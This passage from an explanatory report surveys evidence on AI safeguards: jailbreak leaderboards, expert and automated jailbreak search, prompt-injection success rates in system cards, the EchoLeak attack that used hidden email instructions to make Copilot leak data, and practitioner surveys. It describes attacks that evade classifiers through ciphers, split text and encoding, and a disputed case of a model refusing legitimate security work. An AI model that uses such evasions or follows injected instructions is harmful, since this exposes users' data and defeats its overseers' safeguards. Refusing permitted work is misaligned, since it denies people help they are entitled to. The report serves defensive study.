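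Adversarial training might protect the agent equally well for a single payment of $100,000, also an assumed figure. The company would recover that sum in about 28 months by avoiding AgentBouncer's extra fees, or in three months by avoiding AgentSentinel's. If new attacks forced the company to repeat the training every six months, it would cost about $16,700 a month, over four times AgentBouncer's extra fees and about half of AgentSentinel's.

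## Evidence from deployed systems

The figures in that budget came from experiments, and a commercial product may do better or worse. A product usually combines several safeguards, its owner keeps changing them, and outsiders can't switch one off to measure its effect. But they can attack the whole product, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups reported how hard that was.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

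The research nonprofit FAR.AI has estimated what it costs to break the flagship models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its search in late June and July 2026 for universal jailbreaks on five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in any one subject.

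They started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, and others disguise it or add pressure to comply. The techniques can combine in over 100 million ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each combination went through up to three rounds:

1. Try it on eight requests per subject, and keep it for any subject where it works on at least four.
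2. Try it on 24 new requests in that subject, and keep it if it works on at least half.
3. Run it on all 72 requests in that subject, and count it as universal if it works on at least 75%.

Three automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the answer passed all three. The researchers checked the judges against 600 answers that people had labelled. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

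| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of random combinations broke Grok, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. The red-teamer's combinations worked best on the same models and subjects as the random ones, so they seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

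The dollar figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they depend heavily on how they are calculated. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak and confirming it on about 100 requests, adjusting for near-identical jailbreaks. Their estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. For cyberattacks on Grok, the estimate was $206, compared with a simple average of $24 in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

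The $14,200 is a statistical bound. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, 1,000 random ones would all fail only about 5% of the time. After that many failures, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 1,000, and they calculated what an attacker would have to spend at that rate. The bound therefore depends on how many combinations they tried. It is the same for Claude and GPT, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, because random search found no universal jailbreak in any of these cases.

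The judges missed a third of the real successes in biology, which may partly explain the result there. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. They can't have been spread quite that evenly, because the same judges passed ten biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, a model with no universal jailbreak in biology could be easier to break than the result suggests. This is less of a concern for Claude and GPT, because people who read 200 randomly chosen answers from earlier versions of these models found no real jailbreaks.

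The more serious limitation is that all the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because these need a long search against the live system, although they can be particularly effective against the strongest models. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 commercial models, single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4, but the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7% when the attacker could continue over several turns.

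The ranking has some independent support from a leaderboard run by the security company F5. Fable 5 entered that leaderboard at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, according to F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026).

### How long expert attackers need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures robustness by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long to find in the newer one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies gave the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and over seven hours for the newer one.

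The 40-fold increase in the time needed to break the model is real but probably exaggerates the progress. The attackers broke the older model with a public jailbreak they already knew, so ten minutes was roughly the time it took to try it, but they needed a different attack for the newer model. A company could therefore produce much of the increase by blocking one famous attack, even if new attacks were only slightly harder to find. The comparison also involves only two models.

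AISI still broke every system it had tested by then. Its attacks have also improved. In February 2026, it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems by querying them repeatedly, without access to their internals. If a program can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert would need to find one are a less useful measure of security.

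FAR.AI left out adaptive methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, so the clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show whether either model would withstand it. Either might, because both came out several months after the announcement and their developers had time to respond. An operator might also notice the many queries that the attack sends to a live system.

### What the stronger systems have in common

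Both companies whose models withstood FAR.AI's search protect those models with several safeguards. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection and disruption of misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5, which send flagged requests to a weaker model, trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

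Timm and colleagues credit these layers for the results, but their test shows only a correlation, because they attacked each product as a whole and never removed a layer. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have spent more on refusal training or red-teaming, which could produce the same ranking. An AI supervisor doesn't seem to be enough, since Google uses probes on Gemini, though the version available through Google's API may not have the same safeguards as its consumer products. A single setting can also matter. In Cisco's tests, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on.

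Comparing subjects within one model gives better evidence, because the model and its maker stay the same. Davies reported that the institute needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. There is a similar pattern between versions of Grok. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects they included about as many against the newer version as against the older one, or more.

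Davies attributes these differences to targeted investment, and general intelligence looks like a poor explanation. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, Davies found that a model's score on hard science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. But a company can focus both its classifiers and its refusal training on biology, so comparing subjects doesn't show which of the two caused the differences. The best evidence for the classifiers is still Anthropic's own measurement, in which each layer stopped most of the attacks that had got past the layers before it.

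These defences protect only the models that have them. Davies found models with downloadable weights about 15 times easier to break, because attackers can change the model itself. Attackers can also switch to another company's product. If two models are equally capable of helping with a weapon, the safeguards on the better-defended one achieve little as long as the other costs $58 to break.

### What joint testing changed

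AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also attack safeguards with the developers' help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the Constitutional Classifiers before and after release. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected versions of its models, design documents, lists of known vulnerabilities and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers could therefore develop an attack on an unprotected model and adapt it as they added safeguards. Few criminals would have this much help, but a test that favours the attacker is less likely to miss a serious flaw.

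| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False statements in the input could make the classifiers miss an attack | Patched the flaw |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them | Restructured the safeguards |
| Ciphers and substituted characters hid harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Attackers could split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Changed the filters to cover these blind spots |
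| An automated system could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Used the result to improve the safeguards |

The restructuring was probably the most valuable of these changes. An attacker could have evaded a patch against one encoding by inventing another, so Anthropic redesigned the system to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic's later exchange classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together, addresses the same kind of weakness.

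The account comes from Anthropic, whose own product was being tested, and it gives no attack success rates or search times. It shows that outside testers found serious flaws that Anthropic had missed, but not how much harder the system became to break. Some of the flaws turned up only after release, so testing before release can't replace monitoring.

Other developers have similar arrangements. Davies said the institute had worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

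### Prompt injection in system cards

A system card is a document in which a company describes its tests of a new model. Some cards now report how often prompt injections succeed after a given number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has results for up to 200 attempts:

| Setting | Success on one attempt | Success within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
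| Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% |

Attacks on the same model therefore almost always failed in one product but succeeded easily in another. A model that works through a graphical interface has to read whatever appears on the screen, which gives an attacker more places to hide instructions. The safeguards prevented just over a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

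The figures for the graphical interface also show that repeated attempts weren't independent. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance regardless of the target, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. But about a fifth of the targets withstood all 200 attempts. Some targets were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so an operator could gain a lot by finding out which are easy.

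Anthropic's later models appear to do better. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the Fable 5 card that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% would be tiny as a share of scenarios but could be much more serious as a share of attempts, because 200 independent attempts at that rate would break 56% of scenarios.

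A system card's summary can also leave a more favourable impression than its details do. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes outside researchers who objected that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, and that the card disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The two claims are compatible. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, so one of its predecessors was safer on those tests. The same researchers found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

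Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to injections, across coding, computer use and browsing. It calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections. These comparisons suggest steady progress, but they don't show how likely an attack on a customer's own agent is to succeed. The results will also date quickly, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models in November.

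OpenAI's results vary with the source of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attacker typed instructions directly into the chat, but higher rates when the instructions arrived through tools or outside content. The failure rate for these indirect injections matters more for an agent. Google's results for Gemini 2.5 also differed widely between email and calendar entries.

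An agent that reads hundreds of web pages a day may give attackers hundreds of attempts, so the success rate for a single attack is a poor basis for deciding what to let the agent do. Someone choosing a product should look for the attack success rate after many attempts, measured in the kind of environment where the product will be used and with the safeguards it will have.

### Retraining on automated attacks

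Companies also retrain their models on attacks found by automated search, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. This resembles adversarial training on images, except that a round of attack and retraining can take days or weeks instead of a fraction of a second.

OpenAI described its adversarial training of the ChatGPT Atlas agent in December 2025, in *Continuously Hardening ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model by trial and error to write prompt injections against this agent. The attacking model could test a draft in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the draft. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company still said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

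The developer can see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't, and can use far more computing power than most attackers, so it may find many attacks before anyone else does. But, as with other adversarial training, the protection may not extend to attacks that the developer didn't find.

Testing with a different kind of attacker helps reveal such gaps. Anthropic uses outside red-teamers and a live bug bounty as well as automated adaptive attacks. If people keep finding injections that the automated search missed, the company knows the search is too narrow.

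It is hard to say how much of the recent improvement is due to retraining, because each new model also differs from the last in other ways. To isolate the effect, a company would have to train two otherwise identical versions, one with the attacks and one without, then search for new attacks against both.

### Three defences that failed in use

In an early case from 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a way to make the machine-learning model in Cylance's antivirus software accept known malware. Their method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of one month and on almost 90% of a larger set of 384. The model gave so much weight to the features of certain trusted software that they could outweigh the signs of malware.

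Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and changed the model to detect when a few features dominated the score. It also said that the flaw affected only one of the product's protections. The product has changed since then. No perturbation budget limited the attackers, as is usual with malware.

Layered safeguards failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later leak confidential information while answering an ordinary question, even if the employee hadn't clicked on anything.

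The researchers got past three safeguards. A classifier meant to detect injections missed the email, a filter for outside links failed, and the restrictions on where the page could send data permitted a Microsoft service that an attacker could misuse. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

A better injection classifier would have helped, but it would not have removed the underlying danger. Copilot could read a stranger's text and private files in the same task, and it could send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the theft but made Copilot less useful.

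In the third case, people disagree about whether the defence failed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the jailbreak has been addressed, and Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1.

The security expert Katie Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, saw the incident differently. In an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026), she said the report behind the restrictions described IT experts who asked Fable to help find and fix faults in code. Fable refused one wording of the request and accepted another. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for defensive work.

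The disagreement is partly about the safeguard's purpose. People have to find a fault before they can repair it, and an attacker can use the same information to break in. A classifier that reads only the conversation may be unable to reliably tell the two users apart. Anthropic's separate programme for approved security organizations partly avoids this problem by checking who the users are, but it doesn't help legitimate programmers who haven't been approved.

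FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 about two weeks after access returned, so its clean result applies to the repaired system, not the one Anthropic first released.

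## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ people full-time to defend their models, but most organizations that use machine learning do not. Researchers have asked staff at these other organizations what they fear, what they have seen and what stops them from doing more. The answers help explain why defences go unused, but they contain little about the four families of defence, and many predate the widespread use of language models.

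### What organizations feared

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a model developer and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organizations. They report in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked suitable tools to secure their models. Their detailed results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies didn't answer the question properly, but both figures are nearly nine in ten. Only six organizations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst, more worried about phishing and malware, said it looked "futuristic".

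The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organization most. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. The published counts total 29, one more than the number of organizations. Input modification, randomized smoothing and adversarial training were developed largely to counter adversarial examples, so organizations with these priorities had little reason to adopt them.

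The sample leaned towards cybersecurity, healthcare and government, and it included no startups. An average company in 2020 was probably even less prepared.

A small study from Carnegie Mellon University found a similar order of concerns. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 12 professionals a ten-minute online survey for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described how someone would attack one, and two chose altered inputs. The researchers found some of their participants through posters at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be about three years older than the paper.

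### The attacks people had met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 said that someone or something had already circumvented their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described attacks on models, two by poisoning and three by altered inputs. Of the rest, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify.

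Even those three are doubtful. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them weren't sure anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. So only one person in 139 described what looks like a deliberate attempt to fool a model through its input.

Attacks may have been more common than this, because few organizations were looking for them. None of the 21 data scientists and engineers interviewed for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) monitored their models for attacks. Also, up to 35 of the 139 people in the questionnaire study may have been academics with no industry experience, who would have had less to report.

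Practitioners who dismissed altered inputs as a threat usually had a practical reason. Eleven said an attacker couldn't reach their model's input data, ten said the attack made no sense for their application, and seven doubted anyone would bother. Five confused the model's inputs with its training data.

Grosse and colleagues gave respondents a list of general defensive measures, including documentation, human review, incident response and security testing. Respondents used more of these if they had experienced an attack, expected one, or worked with models that had been in production for longer. Company size made no difference. The list didn't include any of the four defences compared here, so the study can't show how many respondents used them.

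### Whether attackers have the access that research assumes

In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack, while 34.6% were exposed to a black-box attack.

The researchers concluded that academic work is often too generous to the attacker. They point out that many published black-box attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, while only 4.8% of practitioners set a limit in that range. This comparison understates the danger, because systems with higher limits are exposed to the same attacks. In total, 24% of practitioners allowed at least 1,000 queries, which left their systems open to an attack of that size.

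The low white-box figure is also only partly reassuring, because about 48% of the practitioners adapted another organization's model. An attacker who can obtain the original model could use it for a transfer attack.

The researchers collected these answers from April to July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The query limits also provide little information about prompt injection, which doesn't require the attacker to query the model.

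### Knowledge, incentives and organization

Mink and colleagues give the most detailed account of why people don't deploy defences. They recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. They didn't mention security in the advertisement, which avoided attracting only people who already cared about it. Nearly half the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it.

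Lack of knowledge was the most basic barrier. None of the participants had come across the subject in an online course. Three had come across it at university and could each name a threat, but none could describe a defence concretely. Others had learned of attacks through podcasts and social media, which rarely explained how to stop them. Research papers did, but participants found them hard to understand and even harder to turn into working software.

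Some people who knew about the attacks misjudged their own exposure. One participant believed that adversarial examples required access to the company's internal servers, even though the company offered its models through a public interface. Another, at a company whose clients could query its models, assumed that the general security team would stop any attack before it reached the models.

Incentives also discouraged work on defences. Clients and managers set project requirements and almost never asked for protection against these attacks, so working on it took time away from what they had asked for. One participant who did defence work estimated that proper protection would require three or four expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year.

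Lost accuracy was another objection. One participant said a bank would not accept it, because less accurate predictions cost money. Another thought customers would accept it if the project would otherwise collapse. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, about two-thirds of the 12 professionals thought security practices would affect accuracy more than time or general performance. The fear is reasonable, but measured losses range from almost nothing to severe depending on the defence, so it isn't an argument against every defence.

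The last barrier was organizational. Data scientists often didn't know how colleagues had collected the data, and several had never worked with their company's security team. Nobody had clear responsibility for protecting the model. Some participants felt a personal duty to do it, while others assigned the job to IT staff, web developers or the owner of the company.

Many participants would have used a defence if it had come with their usual tools. They said they would look for a Python package or a function in Google's cloud service. Some of the people Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure. Suppliers of language models have since taken on part of this work. A company that uses Claude or Gemini gets some safeguards without building them, but it still has to decide what its own agent may read and do.

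The figure of one in 21 describes a group of freelancers aged 23 to 37, not the whole industry. The researchers set out to find barriers rather than measure how common they were. Many participants worked on sales, property or financial forecasts, where going without a defence may be sensible if outsiders can't influence the model's inputs.

### Using AI in security work

Two larger or more recent studies concern security teams that use AI, rather than teams that defend models against attack. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organizations who monitor computer networks for intrusions. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and covered how these teams used language models and what could go wrong.

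Participants often recommended safeguards they did not have. Nearly all suggested retrieval, in which the model looks up relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Several proposed fine-tuning a model for security work, but nobody had done so. Almost all thought running models on their own servers was a good protection against leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services. One security chief said employees had forwarded company data to private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

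Human review was the main safeguard in use, but some participants admitted that they didn't always check the model's answers, which they blamed on habit, tiredness and time pressure. Most participants still wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. This could make the problem worse, because tired reviewers who see mostly false alarms are more likely to dismiss the next alert without checking it.

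The researchers had left prompt injection off their prepared list of risks, but participants kept raising it. One said that no reliable defence existed, and another wanted a written plan for responding to attacks on language models. One rated the risk as high for public systems and lower for private ones. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot shows the risk of relying on that distinction, because a stranger could reach an internal assistant by sending an email.

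The sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. Participants were unpaid volunteers with experience of language models. Most were from Western Europe, and ten came from the researchers' contacts.

The SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners. Its headline figures are about testers and attackers using AI, not about attacks on models. It found that 61% used AI in red-team work, up from 33% a year earlier, though the systems they tested need not have been AI. It also found that 78% reported confirmed or suspected "AI-enabled" attacks, in which the attacker used AI. The survey's 14 sponsors include companies that sell security products.

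The share of respondents who reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats rose from 45% to 63%, which has some bearing on AI supervision. More teams were using AI by then, so the tools may not have got worse. But the result suggests that people who rely on automated detectors every day have found many faults in them.

### What practitioners said about the four defences

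The most specific comments concern screening inputs. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) reports users' reviews of a protocol that puts guards around a model, including one that flags adversarial inputs. The users were broadly positive, but one worried about the effort of setting it up for every model, and another wanted measurements of the delay it adds. Some objected to telling end users that the system had flagged their input as adversarial, since an attacker could use this to work out how the guard operates. They preferred a generic error message, with the details in an internal log.

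Practitioners mentioned AI supervision mainly as an idea. Some security staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues imagined a second language model that would check the first one's output. They wanted it to catch unintentional errors, but a model that does this well may still miss a deliberate attack. One of the 12 professionals in the Carnegie Mellon study suggested using layers of different models to avoid a single point of failure.

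These studies report no practitioner's opinion of randomized smoothing or adversarial training. Mink and colleagues themselves mention smoothing as an example of the specialized protection that general security measures can't replace. An engineer in the 2020 interviews didn't expect any system to be immune to spoofing, but wanted to know its confidence levels and the worst possible outcome. Smoothing's main benefit, a certified radius, provides part of that information, though the engineer didn't name the method.

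| Study | Who answered | When | Subject | Comments on the four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organizations | By early 2020 | Securing models | None |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | By 2022 | Securing models | None |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists and engineers | By August 2023 | Securing models | Only on the cost of defences in general |
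| Grosse and colleagues, 2024 | 271 practitioners | April to July 2023 | Outsiders' access to models | None |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals | From 2023 | Securing models | One suggestion to layer models |
| *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* | Users of a proposed protocol | By October 2025 | Securing models | Delay, effort and error messages of an input guard |
| Thurner and colleagues | 25 security staff | January 2025 to April 2026 | Using AI in security work | A second model as a checker |
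| SANS Institute | 536 practitioners | 2026 | Using AI in security work | None in the published summary |

Researchers don't always mention the doubts about these defences. Kakkad and colleagues list adversarial training, detectors and feature squeezing among methods "proven effective" against attacks, although adaptive attackers had beaten feature squeezing by 2017. A practitioner who relied on that list would have no reason to test feature squeezing before trusting it.

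### How official guidance compares

Most of the organizations interviewed in 2020 were looking for guidance, and they now have some. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists the three approaches that have held up best against altered inputs: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a network's behaviour. NIST also warns that these approaches reduce accuracy and require more computing. Practitioners had no recorded opinion on two of the three. The document is a catalogue of attacks and mitigations, so it doesn't meet the need Mink's participants described for software they could install.

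For prompt injection, NIST covers training, detection and ways of marking untrusted text, but it also suggests that designers assume some attacks will succeed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position in December 2025, warning that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advises organizations to limit the damage with non-AI controls on what the system can do, and to keep logs that would reveal an attack. If the remaining risk is too high, they may need to use the model for something else.

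This advice is closer to what practitioners already do than the research on the four defences. The people in these studies were familiar with access controls, logging and incident response, and a company can adopt them without hiring a specialist in adversarial machine learning. But these controls help only if the company applies them to what the model can read and do, as well as to who can log in.
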